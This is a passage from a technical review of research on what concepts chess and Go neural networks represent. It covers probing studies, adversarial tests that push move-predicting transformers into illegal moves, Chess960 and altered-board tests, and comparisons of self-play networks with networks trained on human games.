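| The player is in check | 1.00 (0.00) | 1.00 (0.13) |
| The player has the bishop pair | 1.00 (0.82) | 0.86 (0.81) |
| The player can capture en passant | 0.96 (0.00) | 0.90 (0.06) |
| The player can give check | 0.93 (0.19) | 0.54 (0.52) |
| The player has a fork | 0.68 (0.01) | 0.38 (0.07) |
| There is a pinned piece | 0.67 (0.00) | 0.33 (0.25) |
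| The player can capture the queen | 0.66 (0.00) | 0.48 (0.09) |

Two of the perfect scores are weak evidence of chess understanding. The game records mark a check with a plus sign, so the network can read it from the text. Detecting the bishop pair mostly requires counting. If the activations contain a linear signal for a bishop on each square, a probe can add up the 64 signals. Even an untrained network reaches 0.82, presumably because players tend to lose their bishops as the game goes on and the probe can estimate how long the game has lasted.

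Forks and pins are more informative because a probe can't find them by adding up pieces. Whether a knight on c7 forks a king and a rook depends on where those two pieces are. The scores of 0.68 and 0.67 show that much of this information, but far from all of it, is easy to read from the network. Karvonen and colleagues conclude that the network doesn't seem to represent these properties linearly, and that further experiments are needed to tell whether it represents them at all. This seems a little too negative for forks and pins, since probes on an untrained network score almost nothing.

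But those scores near zero exaggerate the contrast. Suppose that 5% of positions contain a fork. A probe that always outputs "no" is right 95% of the time but has an F1 of 0, so an F1 of 0 doesn't mean that the activations contain no information about forks. A probe that finds 68% of the forks, and is right 68% of the time when it predicts one, looks mediocre by F1 (0.68) but excellent by accuracy (96.8%).

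The autoencoders provide weaker evidence. For pins, the best single feature scores only slightly higher on the trained network than on the untrained one. Some features look like tactical concepts. One responds when a rook threatens a queen, wherever the two pieces are, and another when a player can answer a check by creating a pin. But many features only track whether certain characters appear in the text. The low scores could also result from splitting, like the low recall of some features in BT4.

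The experiments also don't show whether the network uses what the probes found. Karvonen and colleagues examined one layer, and they didn't change the network's activations along a fork or pin direction to see whether the predicted move changed. The evidence for tactics is therefore much weaker than the evidence for the board.

Neither this study nor Karvonen's earlier one tested king safety, mobility, space, passed pawns or Stockfish's total evaluation, so their results don't show whether a transformer trained only on move text represents strategic concepts of this kind. Testing for them would be fairly easy, because the networks are public and Stockfish 8 can label the positions automatically, and a negative result would also be informative.

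### Maia-2 is given both the board and the ratings

More is known about strategic concepts in human-imitation models that take the board position as input. Tang and colleagues trained one such model, Maia-2, on 169 million Lichess games. Its input has 18 planes that encode the current pieces, the side to move, castling rights and en passant, but no earlier positions. It also receives both players' ratings, sorted into 11 groups, so it does not have to infer their skill.

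Twelve blocks of convolutions first process the board without using the ratings. Two attention blocks then combine the result with the ratings by changing the queries, the vectors that determine which information attention picks up:

q* = q + (e_a ⊕ e_o)W

Here e_a and e_o are learned vectors for the ratings of the player to move and the opponent, ⊕ joins them into one list, and W is a learned matrix. Changing the player's rating alters the predicted move in up to 22% of positions, while changing the opponent's rating alters it in at most 6%.

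Tang and colleagues probed Maia-2 for chess concepts before and after its attention blocks, using much the same method as the AlphaZero study. After these blocks, the probes recovered Stockfish's overall evaluation more accurately when Maia-2 was imitating stronger players. They recovered the bishop pair and a possible capture of the queen about equally well at every rating. The researchers explain that these two concepts are close to the rules of chess and so depend less on skill.

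The evaluation was also harder to read after the attention blocks than before them. Tang and colleagues suggest that the network may be adjusting for the imperfections of human players. Another possibility is that the network has begun to choose a move, as may also happen in AlphaZero's late layers. That could explain why the evaluation becomes harder to read, but not, by itself, why it stays more readable at higher ratings.

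As well as human moves, Maia-2 was trained to predict which moves are legal, which piece the player would capture and whether the move would give check. A network that has learned to list the legal moves already has most of what it needs to recognise that it can capture the queen. Being able to read such concepts from Maia-2 is therefore poor evidence that they arise from imitation alone.

### Does a simulated beginner lack the concepts?

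When Maia-2 imitates a weak player and leaves a piece undefended, it may not have represented the threat, or it may have represented it and made the move anyway. In *Playing Dumb*, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) tried to distinguish these possibilities using 172 yes-or-no concepts. Of these, 128 concern single squares, such as whether the player has a piece on e4 with more attackers than defenders. Four concern king and queen safety. The other 40 are tactical and positional concepts that follow the AlphaZero study, such as forks, pins, connected rooks and control of an open file.

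Linear probes were right about these concepts 96.0% of the time after the first attention block and 95.9% after the second. Accuracy hardly depended on the rating Maia-2 was imitating, with an average standard deviation of 0.57 percentage points across the 11 rating groups. Probes fitted at the highest rating were still about 93% accurate on activations at the lowest. Evidently, a probe can find nearly all of the threats in this list even when Maia-2 is imitating a beginner.

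The design of Maia-2 makes this result less surprising. The ratings enter only after the convolutions have processed the board, and the attention blocks add their output to their input. Most of the information about threats can therefore pass through unchanged, whatever the rating. The result would be more surprising in a network that combined the ratings with the board from the first layer.

Jiao and colleagues next tested whether the information was good enough to produce better moves. They collected 1.15 million positions in which Maia-2 blunders at the lowest rating but finds the best move at higher ones. They then retrained only the final layer, which turns activations into move scores, separately for each of 71 concepts. In the lowest rating band, the share of best moves rose from 14.4% to 82.8%. When they trained the final layer only on activations from the highest rating, the share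 in the lowest band still reached 80.0%.

The final layer can only use what the activations contain, so this is good evidence that the weak-player activations contain information that could support stronger moves. But the task is easier than it might seem, because for each concept Jiao and colleagues kept only positions in which the best move deals with that concept. If the concept is an underdefended enemy piece on e5, the best move will typically capture on e5. A retrained layer could therefore improve a great deal by favouring captures on e5, without judging whether the capture is good.

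Jiao and colleagues also found that a layer retrained for one concept usually did worse than the original on positions selected for other concepts. They take this as a sign that retraining brings out knowledge about the specific concept, but a layer that had only learned to capture on one square would also do badly on those positions. Adding positions where the threat exists but the best move is elsewhere would help distinguish the two explanations.

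They also used a sparse autoencoder to amplify features associated with each concept. This raised the share of best moves in the lowest band to 42.7%, compared with 16.3% for randomly chosen features, while the average accuracy of the concept probes changed by less than one percentage point. The comparison with random features rules out the possibility that any disturbance would help. The problem with the selection remains, because drawing attention to a threat is bound to help when the best move always deals with that threat.

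*Playing Dumb* and *Maia-2* seem to disagree about whether readability depends on skill because they measured different things. In *Playing Dumb*, Jiao and colleagues used concepts that follow directly from the current position, and the readability of these stayed constant across skill levels. In *Maia-2*, Tang and colleagues found the same for the bishop pair and the queen capture, which also follow directly from the position. Only the readability of Stockfish's evaluation, which combines many features, varied with skill. Jiao and colleagues note that their list leaves out long-term judgements and plans of several moves, so the simulated beginner might still lack those.

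*Identifying Concepts Used by Human-Like Neural Network Chess Engines* reports that many concepts become easier to read as the skill of the imitated players rises. This would be compatible with Maia-2's constant scores across ratings if each skill level had its own network, as in the original Maia. A network trained only on weak players' games might never develop a concept that Maia-2 learned from strong players and kept available at every rating. The study also finds that simpler concepts peak in early layers and complex ones emerge later, much as the threat of mate does in AlphaZero.

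### Stronger play draws on later attention heads

If Maia-2 has much the same concepts available at every rating, something else must change when it imitates a stronger player. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* looks for such a change in a 23-million-parameter version of MAIA-3, which, like Maia-2, receives the board and the players' ratings. The network has 128 attention heads across eight layers. The study removed one head at a time at each of 19 ratings from 700 to 2500 and measured how much the score of a chosen move changed.

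It summarised the results as an average depth:

depth = Σ ℓ·m_ℓ / Σ m_ℓ

where m_ℓ is the total effect of the heads in layer ℓ. Suppose that heads in layer 2 have an effect of 0.6 and heads in layer 6 an effect of 0.2. The average depth is then (2 × 0.6 + 6 × 0.2) / 0.8 = 3. If the effect in layer 6 grows to 0.6, the average rises to 4, although layer 2 contributes as much as before.

The study applied this measure to forks that attack the king and queen at once. Between ratings of 700 and 2500, the average depth rose by 0.88 layers for knight forks and by 0.52 to 0.55 layers for forks by pawns, bishops and rooks. It rose at each of the 18 rating steps. One head in an early layer kept a roughly constant effect, while two heads in later layers became four to eight times as influential and accounted for 30% of the total effect on knight forks at 2500. One of these two links squares that are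 a knight's move apart, much like the knight heads in Leela.

Growing confidence in good moves can't fully explain the shift, because the shift also occurs for blunders. In the same positions, the average depth for the most probable blunder rose by 0.21 to 0.32 layers even as its probability fell. The rating therefore has a general effect on depth, with an additional effect for some tactics.

Later layers do not correspond to later moves in a calculation, so the shift is not comparable to the evidence, cited in the study, that stronger human players plan further ahead. If the shift reflected longer calculation, it should be larger for longer checkmates. After subtracting the shift for the best other move in each position, it is largest for mate in one, at 0.15 layers, compared with 0.10 for mate in two and 0.12 for mate in three.

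The study also compares the shift for a fork with the shifts for its parts. With knights, the shift was 0.40 layers for a check alone and 0.34 for an attack on the queen alone, but 0.86 for a fork that combined them. The paper describes this as consistent with the network treating a fork as more than the sum of its parts. However, the shifts are changes in weighted averages, which aren't generally additive, so the comparison is weak evidence that the network represents forks separately.

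### How far the scores can be compared with AlphaZero's

The head-removal results can't be compared with AlphaZero's concept scores because they don't measure whether a concept can be read from the network. Among the probing studies, Jiao and colleagues' results for yes-or-no concepts are the closest to comparable. Like McGrath and colleagues, they used sparse linear probes and equal numbers of positive and negative positions. Their average accuracy of 96% would be 0.92 on the AlphaZero scale, where guessing scores 0. But three-quarters of their concepts are threats on single squares, unlike the concepts tested in AlphaZero, so the average is little evidence of which network represents forks or the bishop pair better.

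Tang and colleagues tested for Stockfish's overall evaluation with the same kind of probe and the same measure, r², as the AlphaZero study. Only the broad pattern is comparable, because they plot the results against skill and use positions from Lichess instead of ChessBase. In both networks, the evaluation is easier to read from the middle layers than from those near the output. Their yes-or-no scores don't match AlphaZero's because they tested on unbalanced positions and averaged the F1 for "yes" and "no".

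The scores for the transcript-trained network are the hardest to compare. Karvonen and colleagues tested the bishop pair and queen capture, which also appear in the AlphaZero study, but they reported F1 on a set of positions without balancing the answers. Their score of 0.66 for queen capture therefore can't show that the network represents this concept less clearly than AlphaZero does. A fair test would use the same positions for both networks and account for the fact that only AlphaZero receives the queen's position as input.

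## Do these representations hold in positions unlike the training games?

Unusual positions can show whether a probe detects a concept or only the patterns that normally accompany it. In most human games, for example, a safe king has castled and stands behind pawns that have not moved. A probe that detected only this arrangement would score well on king safety if all its positions came from such games, but it would fail on positions where the king is safe somewhere else.

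Few studies have tested whether concept representations hold in positions unlike the training games. Researchers have more often checked whether a network still makes legal moves or gives consistent evaluations in strange positions, which is less direct evidence about the representations.

### Steering a network toward an illegal move

Balogh and Jelasity tested whether their 24 transcript-trained transformers are sound. They call a network sound if its most probable move is legal after every possible legal sequence of moves. Nobody can check every sequence, but one counterexample shows that a network is unsound. To look for one, an attacking program plays White, making only legal moves, and the network replies as Black with its most probable continuation.

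The strongest attacker in their main comparison looks one move ahead. For each legal move a, it calculates

f(a) = max M(b | s, a), over all illegal replies b

where s is the game so far and M is the probability the network gives to reply b. It then plays the move with the highest f. Suppose the most probable illegal reply has a probability of 1% after one White move and 20% after another. The attacker plays the second move, even though the network will probably still reply legally, and repeats the calculation on the next turn. A variant adds up the probabilities of all illegal replies instead of taking the largest.

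Balogh and Jelasity combined six sets of training games with four objectives. The networks have 86 million parameters each and read UCI notation. The first objective is the usual next-token prediction. The second trains the network to give equal probability to every legal continuation, so it learns which moves are legal but not which ones players prefer. The other two add a board probe to these objectives and train it together with the network.

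The table shows how often the variant attack succeeded against networks trained without the additional probe. Each game began with ten moves from a training game, five by each player.

| Training games | Legal moves in ordinary games (next-token network) | Games with an error: next-token network | Games with an error: all-legal-moves network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 random | 96.3% | 100% | 100% |
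| 2 million random | 99.1% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| 10 million random | 99.9% | 99.4% | 96.7% |
| 500,000 high-quality | 96.4% | 100% | 100% |
| 8 million played by Stockfish | 99.8% | 64.4% | 98.5% |
| 16 million human, from Lichess | 99.9% | 48.1% | 95.1% |

None of the networks is sound. If the Lichess network's errors were independent, its 99.85% rate of legal moves would give it about a 95% chance of making 35 moves in a row without an error, but under the attack it made an error in nearly half of the games.

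This network does considerably better in familiar positions. The original attack succeeded in about 38% of games that began with moves from the training data. When the games began with 20, 40 or 60 random legal moves instead, the rate rose to 66.7%, 78.5% and 86.4%. For an opponent that moved at random, without trying to cause errors, the rate rose from 10.7% to 49.5% when the games began with 60 random moves. Balogh and Jelasity suggest that networks trained on good games look sound because their own sensible moves lead back to familiar positions.

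The failure rates include errors that have little to do with knowing where the pieces are. A network also fails if it predicts the end of a game that is not over under the rules. In one comparison, the Lichess network chose moves for both White and Black, and a program corrected White's illegal ones. The network failed in 28.7% of these games, with incorrect endings accounting for 21.2 percentage points. Some of these endings may be good imitations of human play, since 70% of the Lichess games end early, for instance by resignation. This explanation does not apply to the networks trained on random games, which all end according to the rules.

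Game length also distorts the comparison between training objectives. Against the random opponent, the Lichess network trained on all legal moves failed in 91.4% of games, but illegal moves and incorrect endings account for only 16.7 percentage points of that. Much of the rest may be output that isn't a move, which the study lists as a separate error type. These games lasted 132 moves on average after the opening, close to the limit of 150 moves in the training data. The next-token network's games lasted only 50 moves, presumably because it often checkmated the random opponent quickly, while a network with no preference among legal moves plays aimlessly.

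Balogh and Jelasity found that many networks become extremely unreliable past the length of the longest training game, and conclude that the networks don't use an abstract board representation that is independent of game length. That doesn't follow, because the networks use the GPT-2 design, which learns a separate vector for each place in the text. The vectors for places beyond the longest training game are untrained, and could disrupt a network's output even if its internal board was otherwise good.

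### Why a readable board did not prevent illegal moves

Another attacker chose the moves that would most increase a board probe's error. If the network relied on the board that the probe reads, this attack should have produced many illegal moves. The attack did make the probe less accurate, but the Lichess network played an illegal move in only about 6% of its games, fewer than against the random opponent.

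In most of the errors caused by this attack, the probe's board was accurate enough to show that the move was illegal. Only 19.3% of the Lichess network's illegal moves were legal on the probe's board. When the researchers trained the probe together with the network, the probe classified almost every square correctly and that share fell to 2.3%. But joint training barely protected the network against the strongest attack, which succeeded in 65.9% of games after 20 random moves, compared with 66.7% without joint training.

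Balogh and Jelasity also calculated which changes to the last layer's activations would improve the probe's answer and which would improve the predicted move. The two directions were nearly perpendicular, with an average cosine of at most 0.034, which is about the size typical of two random directions in a 768-dimensional space. The board and the move therefore seem to occupy separate parts of the last layer.

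But that could be true even if the network used the board in its middle layers. Balogh and Jelasity didn't probe those layers, where Karvonen's interventions had most of their effect.

The types of illegal move suggest that a network could represent the pieces fairly well in unfamiliar positions and still fail to apply the rules to them. For every network, the most common errors included trying to move a piece that cannot move, for example because it has to stay in place to block a check, and more complicated violations such as jumping over a piece. A network can make these errors because it represents the board incorrectly, or because it fails to work out which moves a correctly represented board allows. Attempts to move a missing piece or an opponent's piece would be clearer evidence that the network had lost track of the board.

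### Tracking the board in random games

Walker and Lyons separated these two abilities by having networks output the position instead of a move. They trained the networks on human games but also tested them on 10,000 games of random legal moves. The random games averaged 328 moves, compared with 69 for the human games, so they ran a second test with the random games cut to the lengths of the human ones. The table gives the share of positions that their transformers got entirely right.

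| Parameters | Human games | Random games of the same length | Full random games |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.1 million | 26.7% | 12.4% | 2.6% |
| 7.8 million | 74.4% | 39.1% | 8.6% |
| 18.1 million | 99.86% | 92.5% | 59.5% |
| 36.7 million | 99.96% | 97.4% | 72.9% |

The largest transformer made errors on 2.6% of positions in the shortened random games, roughly 65 times its error rate on human games. It made no errors in 76.6% of these random games, compared with 99.6% of the human games. Every combination of starting square, destination and promotion in the random games also occurred in training, so the difficulty must come from how the moves combine.

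Even so, 97.4% is a high score for positions unlike those in training. Only 2.3% of the positions in the full random games also appeared in the training games, ignoring move counters. The transformer must have learned much of how moves change the board, although it trained only on human games. But part of its accuracy on human games apparently depended on patterns common in human play.

Full random games are also harder because they are long. Between moves 400 and 420, the largest transformer got almost no complete position right, but it got 96% of the individual labels right, or about three errors among the 75 labels for each position. Some of these errors are in the move counters, not the pieces. Across all the full random games, it placed every piece correctly in 81.3% of positions and got the counters right in 84.9%.

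Mamba-3, a recurrent network, did better than the largest transformer, getting 99.0% of positions correct in the shortened random games and 81.1% in the full ones. How accurately a network tracks the board in unfamiliar positions therefore depends on its architecture as well as its training games. A network trained only to predict moves, rather than to report the board, may do worse.

### Legal moves on impossible-looking boards

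When a network receives the board as input, unusual positions test only how it uses the pieces, because it doesn't have to reconstruct the board from the moves. In *Out-of-Distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) trained a transformer with 270 million parameters on about 525 million positions from Lichess games. It learned to predict the move Stockfish rated best from a line of text listing the pieces, so its training used neither self-play nor game transcripts.

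The researchers removed training positions in which a player had more pieces of one type than at the start, such as three queens or two bishops on same-coloured squares. They then tested the network on these and other unfamiliar positions. In Chess960, the pieces behind the pawns start in a shuffled order.

| Test positions | Legal moves | Same move as Stockfish |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary positions | 100% | 56.3% |
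| Ordinary puzzles | 100% | 70.5% |
| Puzzles with extra pieces or same-coloured bishops | 99.6% | 67.7% |
| Other positions with extra pieces | 97.2% | 30.5% |
| Other positions with same-coloured bishops | 97.6% | 30.6% |
| Chess960 starting positions | 96.5% | 22.7% |
| Artificial boards with up to 15 white knights and 4 white rooks | 90.2% | 2.0% |

The network evidently learned rules for moving pieces that carry over to new arrangements. Its choice of moves is harder to judge, because a player with three queens often has many winning moves and the network need not choose the same one as Stockfish. The puzzles avoid this problem, since any move other than the solution makes the position considerably worse. Agreement with Stockfish was only 2.8 percentage points lower on the unfamiliar puzzles, a difference that could easily be chance with 1,000 puzzles in each set.

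A pinned piece was on the board in 342 of the unfamiliar puzzles, and the network illegally moved one in only four of them. These were its only illegal moves in the set. It must therefore respond to most pins in some way, unless the best move tended to involve another piece. Mészáros and colleagues tested only the network's behaviour and did not look for a representation of pins.

Whole games in Chess960 gave mixed results. The network was 115 Elo points stronger than a weakened Stockfish (level 2) in standard chess, but 124 points weaker than it in Chess960. On Lichess, its ratings in the two games were similar, at 1550 and 1571. Mészáros and colleagues suggest that people also rely on memorised openings and so play worse in Chess960, while Stockfish searches for the best move the same way in both. If so, playing worse from a shuffled start is weak evidence that a network lacks human concepts,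 because human players may have the same difficulty.

### Six human concepts in Chess960

Lomasov and colleagues examined the layers of a closely related network trained on Stockfish's evaluations of positions from human games. The network was not trained on self-play or move transcripts, so the results do not transfer directly to AlphaZero or to Karvonen's networks.

Experts rated above 2200 labelled 240 positions from high-level Chess960 games, 40 for each of six concepts. The next table compares the accuracy of the sparse probes when trained and tested on the same study's standard chess positions, when trained on standard chess and tested on Chess960, and when trained and tested on Chess960.

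| Concept | Standard chess | Trained on standard, tested on Chess960 | Chess960 only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advancing the a-, b- or c-pawns | 83.3% | 76.5% | 74.2% |
| Advancing the f-, g- or h-pawns | 84.6% | 75.8% | 68.7% |
| Control of the centre | 77.2% | 72.9% | 74.6% |
| Knight outposts | 83.6% | 72.4% | 72.5% |
| Open files and diagonals | 78.3% | 71.3% | 65.6% |
| Pawn play in the centre | 85.7% | 74.6% | 76.5% |

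The paper describes the decline as 10–20%, but scores fell by 1.5 to 11.7 percentage points across its three kinds of probe. With only 40 examples per concept, a drop for one concept could be due to chance, but the overall decline probably isn't, since scores fell for all six concepts with all three probes.

Lomasov and colleagues conclude that the network relies on memorised patterns instead of abstract understanding. The last column makes this doubtful. If the network represented a concept differently in Chess960, a probe trained on Chess960 positions should do better there than one trained only on standard chess. On average, it did slightly worse, at 72.0% compared with 73.9%. This may be because it had fewer than 200 training positions, but the standard probes clearly kept much of their accuracy. The two sets also came from different experts, who may have applied the labels differently,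 and the Chess960 positions may be harder to classify.

### Do low scores in deep layers mean alien concepts?

The decline with depth, from up to 85% in early layers to 50–65% by layer 15, also occurs on standard positions, so it is separate from the decline between standard chess and Chess960. The decline with depth could come from a change in how the network encodes the same concepts, rather than from the "alien" representations that Lomasov and colleagues infer.

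The researchers fitted new probes at each layer, so a change in a concept's direction within the activations would not by itself lower the score. The score would fall if the concept no longer had a linear form, if it had spread over too many activations for a sparse probe to detect, or if the information had moved to another token. Probes can miss information that is present, as the early linear probes of Othello-GPT did with the colours of the discs.

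All three probes could easily miss a concept that the network represents on the tokens for particular squares. The network spreads its information over 79 tokens, but the sparse and logistic probes read only the token that the network uses to estimate the probability of a move. The third probe reads all the tokens, but it first combines them with a single set of weights, and its accuracy was only 57% to 67% even on standard chess.

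The input also includes a token for a move, and the researchers recorded the activations for the move the network chose. Some of the early success may therefore come from the move itself. A probe for "advancing the f-, g- or h-pawns" could do well just by detecting which pawn the chosen move advances. Deeper layers have to combine the move and the position into an estimate of how good the move is, and by then the type of move may no longer be easy to read. Fitting the same probes to the move alone would show how much of the 85% it explains, but the study doesn't include this control or one with an untrained network.

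To call the deep representations alien, researchers would need evidence about what replaces the human concepts. They could look for features in the deep layers that strongly affect the chosen move and ask strong players whether they recognise those features. If a more flexible probe with many more labelled positions could still find the six concepts, a change in how the network encodes them would be the better explanation. If no probe could find them, the network might have finished using them. The same possibilities apply to the concepts that fade in AlphaZero's later layers.

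### Self-play engines on rotated and altered boards

The AlphaZero probes passed a mild test of this kind, because their positions came from human games rather than self-play. These games began from the normal starting position and contained mostly sensible moves, so many of the positions probably resembled those in the training games.

Stronger tests of self-play engines have looked at their evaluations and moves. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) compared Leela's evaluations of positions that should have the same value. For example, rotating the board by 90 degrees doesn't change the value of a position without pawns or castling rights. The researchers generated 200,000 artificial positions of this kind, applied seven rotations or reflections to each and recorded the largest difference in evaluation. They also tested 400,000 positions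 from a database of games. Leela searched 400 positions for each evaluation, which ranged from −1 to 1, the same scale as AlphaZero's value.

| Comparison | Differences above 0.1 | Differences above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Rotating or reflecting artificial positions | 6.1% | 0.09% |
| Before and after Leela's recommended move | 2.6% | 0.03% |
| Before and after the only legal move | 0.4% | 0.01% |
| Exchanging the two players' positions | 0.07% | below 0.01% |

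Leela is consistent in most cases, but its rare errors can be severe. In one position from a master-level game, it gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a rook move that reduced the chance to zero. Increasing the search eightfold reduced the frequency of such failures only by a factor of 3 to 6.6. A program designed to look for failures found up to nine times as many on rotated boards as random sampling did.

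The higher rate on artificial positions does not show that unfamiliarity caused the errors, because Fluri and colleagues took the largest difference across several versions of each board, which is more likely to be large than the difference from a single comparison. The very low rate after exchanging the players' positions may partly result from how the board is encoded. If Leela's input shows the board from the viewpoint of the player to move, as AlphaZero's does, the network receives nearly identical inputs for both versions.

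*Impartial Games* (2022) presents chess positions in which the winning move depends on parity (whether some number is odd or even), and reports that Leela has difficulty finding that move. Parity matters to human players too, for instance in pawn endings where the side that runs out of spare moves has to give way. The difficulty suggests that Leela may lack a general concept of parity, but it could also represent parity and weigh it badly.

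Evidence from Go shows that self-play doesn't protect a network from simple mistakes. *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?* (2022) slightly altered positions from real games while keeping the right move obvious to people. AlphaZero-like programs, even when using search, made errors that beginners would recognise. *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (2023) points out that locating strategic concepts inside AlphaZero has not solved this robustness problem.

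None of these four works probes for concepts in the positions where the engine goes wrong, so they don't show whether the engine no longer represents the concept, gives it the wrong weight or fails for an unrelated reason. Leela's networks are public, so researchers could test this directly. Stockfish 8's concept functions can score most Chess960 positions and many artificial ones without expert labels, so researchers could fit probes on ordinary games and measure how much less accurate the probes are on these other positions. Positions where Leela's evaluation changes after a rotation would be especially useful, because rotation doesn't change a concept such as material, and any change in the probe's output would be an error.

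## Does the source of the games decide which concepts are learned?

Chess programs now learn from their own games and from those of stronger players, as Klein (2022) points out in *Neural Networks for Chess*. If the source of the games decides which concepts a network learns, self-play networks should learn different concepts than networks trained on human games, even when the two are otherwise alike. However, researchers have probed few networks that differ only in the source of their games.

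### Which comparisons change only the games?

The table sorts the chess networks by who played the training games and by what the network receives as input.

| | Board as input | Moves only |
|---|---|---|
| Human games | The Maia models, tested for tactics, threats and Stockfish's evaluation | Karvonen's networks, tested for board state, player skill and a few tactics |
| Engine or random games | AlphaZero, Leela and Stockfish's neural network, tested for many tactical and strategic concepts | Balogh and Jelasity's networks trained on random games or Stockfish's games, tested for board state |

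AlphaZero and Karvonen's networks differ in both the source of their games and the form of their input, so comparing them can't separate the effect of the games from the effect of the input.

The studies that changed little besides the games all used networks that read moves. Balogh and Jelasity trained networks of the same design on six sets of games. Two of the sets had 500,000 games each, one of random games and the other of high-quality games, and networks trained on them made legal moves almost equally often. But Balogh and Jelasity tested only whether these networks represent the board. None of the studies described so far tested for strategic concepts such as king safety, mobility or passed pawns in a network that had read only the moves of engine games or random games.

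Among networks that receive the board, the original Maia uses Leela's design, but McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg compared the two networks' moves, not their concepts. Leela-CF and MAIA-3 also share a design but differ in size, depth and training objective. In the top row, Maia-2 and Karvonen's networks both learned from Lichess games, but Maia-2 also receives the players' ratings and has a different architecture.

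The transformer that Lomasov and colleagues probed doesn't fit in either row, because its training positions came from human games but Stockfish supplied the evaluations. "The source of the games" can therefore mean where the positions come from or what the network learns to predict about them, and AlphaZero's self-play changes both. A cleaner test would be to train the same network twice to predict the next move, once on human games and once on an equal number of Leela's games, and then fit the same probes to both versions.

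### AlphaGo Zero and a copy trained on human games

The closest existing test comes from Go. AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's predecessor, learned the game entirely by self-play. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues also trained a network with the same architecture on amateur games, then tested how well both networks predicted the moves and results of professional games.

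| Network | Professional moves predicted | Error in forecasting results |
|---|---|---|
| Human games, 20 blocks, 3 days of training | 54.3% | 0.207 |
| Self-play, 20 blocks, 3 days of training | 49.0% | 0.177 |
| Self-play, 40 blocks, 40 days of training | 51.3% | 0.180 |

The network trained on human games was 5.3 percentage points more accurate at predicting the professionals' moves than AlphaGo Zero's self-play network of the same size. But AlphaGo Zero was beating the human-trained player within the first 24 hours of self-play.

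Self-play also gave better forecasts of who would win the professional games. The table gives mean squared errors, and always forecasting an even game would score 0.25. The smaller self-play network's error was 29% below that baseline, and the human-trained network's was 17% below it. Silver and colleagues write at one point that the human-trained network forecast the results better, which their own figures contradict.

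The networks' training differed in more than the source of the games. For each position, the human-trained network learned to predict only the move the player chose, while AlphaGo Zero learned to predict the probability its search gave each move. These probabilities can show that two moves are about equally good, which a single human game can't show. The researchers also multiplied the human-trained network's error in forecasting results by 0.01 during training to keep it from memorising them, which may have made its forecasts worse. AlphaGo Zero's games also improved as it learned, while the set of human games stayed the same.

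Silver and colleagues suggest that AlphaGo Zero may be learning a strategy "qualitatively different to human play". The gap in move prediction is weak evidence for this, since only the human-trained network was trained to predict human moves. The gap is also similar to the one between Leela and the Maia models in chess. With a larger network and longer training, the gap in Go shrank to 3.0 points. Stronger play may have brought the network's moves closer to those of professionals, though the larger size could also have helped.

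Two players with the same concepts can choose different moves. Both may see that a group of stones is in danger, for example, but disagree about whether to save it. Silver and colleagues did not probe either network for concepts, so their experiment shows only that the training data affect which moves a network chooses.

"Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge" also compared four network designs trained on the same two million self-play games, each combined with AlphaGo Zero's search. Switching from a plain convolutional network to a residual one improved playing strength by more than 600 Elo points, and combining the policy and value in one network added about 600 more. Architecture can evidently make a large difference even when the games are the same, so we can learn little about the effect of the games by comparing networks of different designs.

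### Go terms in an imitation network and a self-play network

Tomlin, He and Klein (2022), in *Understanding Game-Playing Agents with Natural Language Annotations*, compared concepts rather than moves in two Go networks. One had learned to imitate moves from 228,000 games and played at a rating of about 1900. The other was ELF OpenGo, a much stronger open-source program that learned in much the same way as AlphaGo Zero. The researchers collected 9,524 games on full-sized boards, with 458,182 comments by volunteer reviewers, and fitted linear probes to both networks to predict which terms a reviewer would use about a position.

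Each score below is the probability that a probe ranks a random position whose comment contains the term higher than a random position whose comment does not. Guessing gives 0.5.

| Term | Meaning | Imitation | Self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pincer | Attack on a stone approaching a corner | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Joseki | Standard sequence of moves | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Fuseki | Opening | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Ko | Repeated capture | 0.80 | 0.86 |
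| Atari | Threat to capture | 0.69 | 0.73 |
| Eye | Surrounded empty space | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| Cut | Move that separates two groups | 0.64 | 0.65 |

The two networks' scores had a correlation of 0.97 across words, and most words were slightly easier to predict from the self-play network. If a network needed human games to learn the distinctions that human reviewers make, the imitation network should have had a clear advantage.

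The correlation of 0.97 exaggerates how similar the networks are, because both sets of probes used the same positions and comments. Reviewers probably use "fuseki" mostly when there are few stones on the board, so any network that preserves the number of stones will do well on that word. Even the ordinary word "opponents" scored 0.85 and 0.89. Tomlin and colleagues found that the Go terms were significantly easier to predict from the imitation network than from an untrained copy, so training contributed. The correlation between the trained and untrained networks' scores would be a useful baseline.

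This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the games either, because the networks also differ in architecture, input and strength. For example, ELF OpenGo receives a partial history of the game, which may help it with ko. However, the similarity despite these differences is some evidence that the human terms describe something useful enough that both networks learned to represent it.

### Four explanations for shared concepts

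Several explanations could account for the concepts that self-play networks and people share, and more than one may be true. Each leads to a prediction that the others do not.

| Explanation | Distinctive prediction |
|---|---|
| Usefulness: the rules and the goal of winning make certain features useful to any learner | Networks will learn a human concept poorly if it doesn't help them to win |
| Inheritance: training without human games still uses human-made rules and a human-designed description of the board | A different description of the board will lead to different concepts, even with the same game and goal |
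| Selective search: researchers test for human concepts in positions from human games | Human concepts will be much harder to find in positions that no person produced |
| Natural abstraction: different learners settle on the same summaries of the world | Networks with different designs and goals will also share features that have no human name |

The natural abstraction hypothesis, associated with the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth, starts from the observation that most details of one part of the world have little effect on distant parts. A small summary therefore captures nearly everything that matters at a distance, and many kinds of learner should find the same one. In chess, material might be such a summary, because it predicts the eventual result quite well without describing where every piece stands. AlphaZero learned without human data, but finding some human concepts in it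 would not be strong evidence for this hypothesis, because the other three explanations also predict them.

### Usefulness explains piece values and wasted moves in Hex

When training penalises the squared error (z − v)², the best possible forecast for a position s is the average result of the games that reach it:

v(s) = E[z | s]

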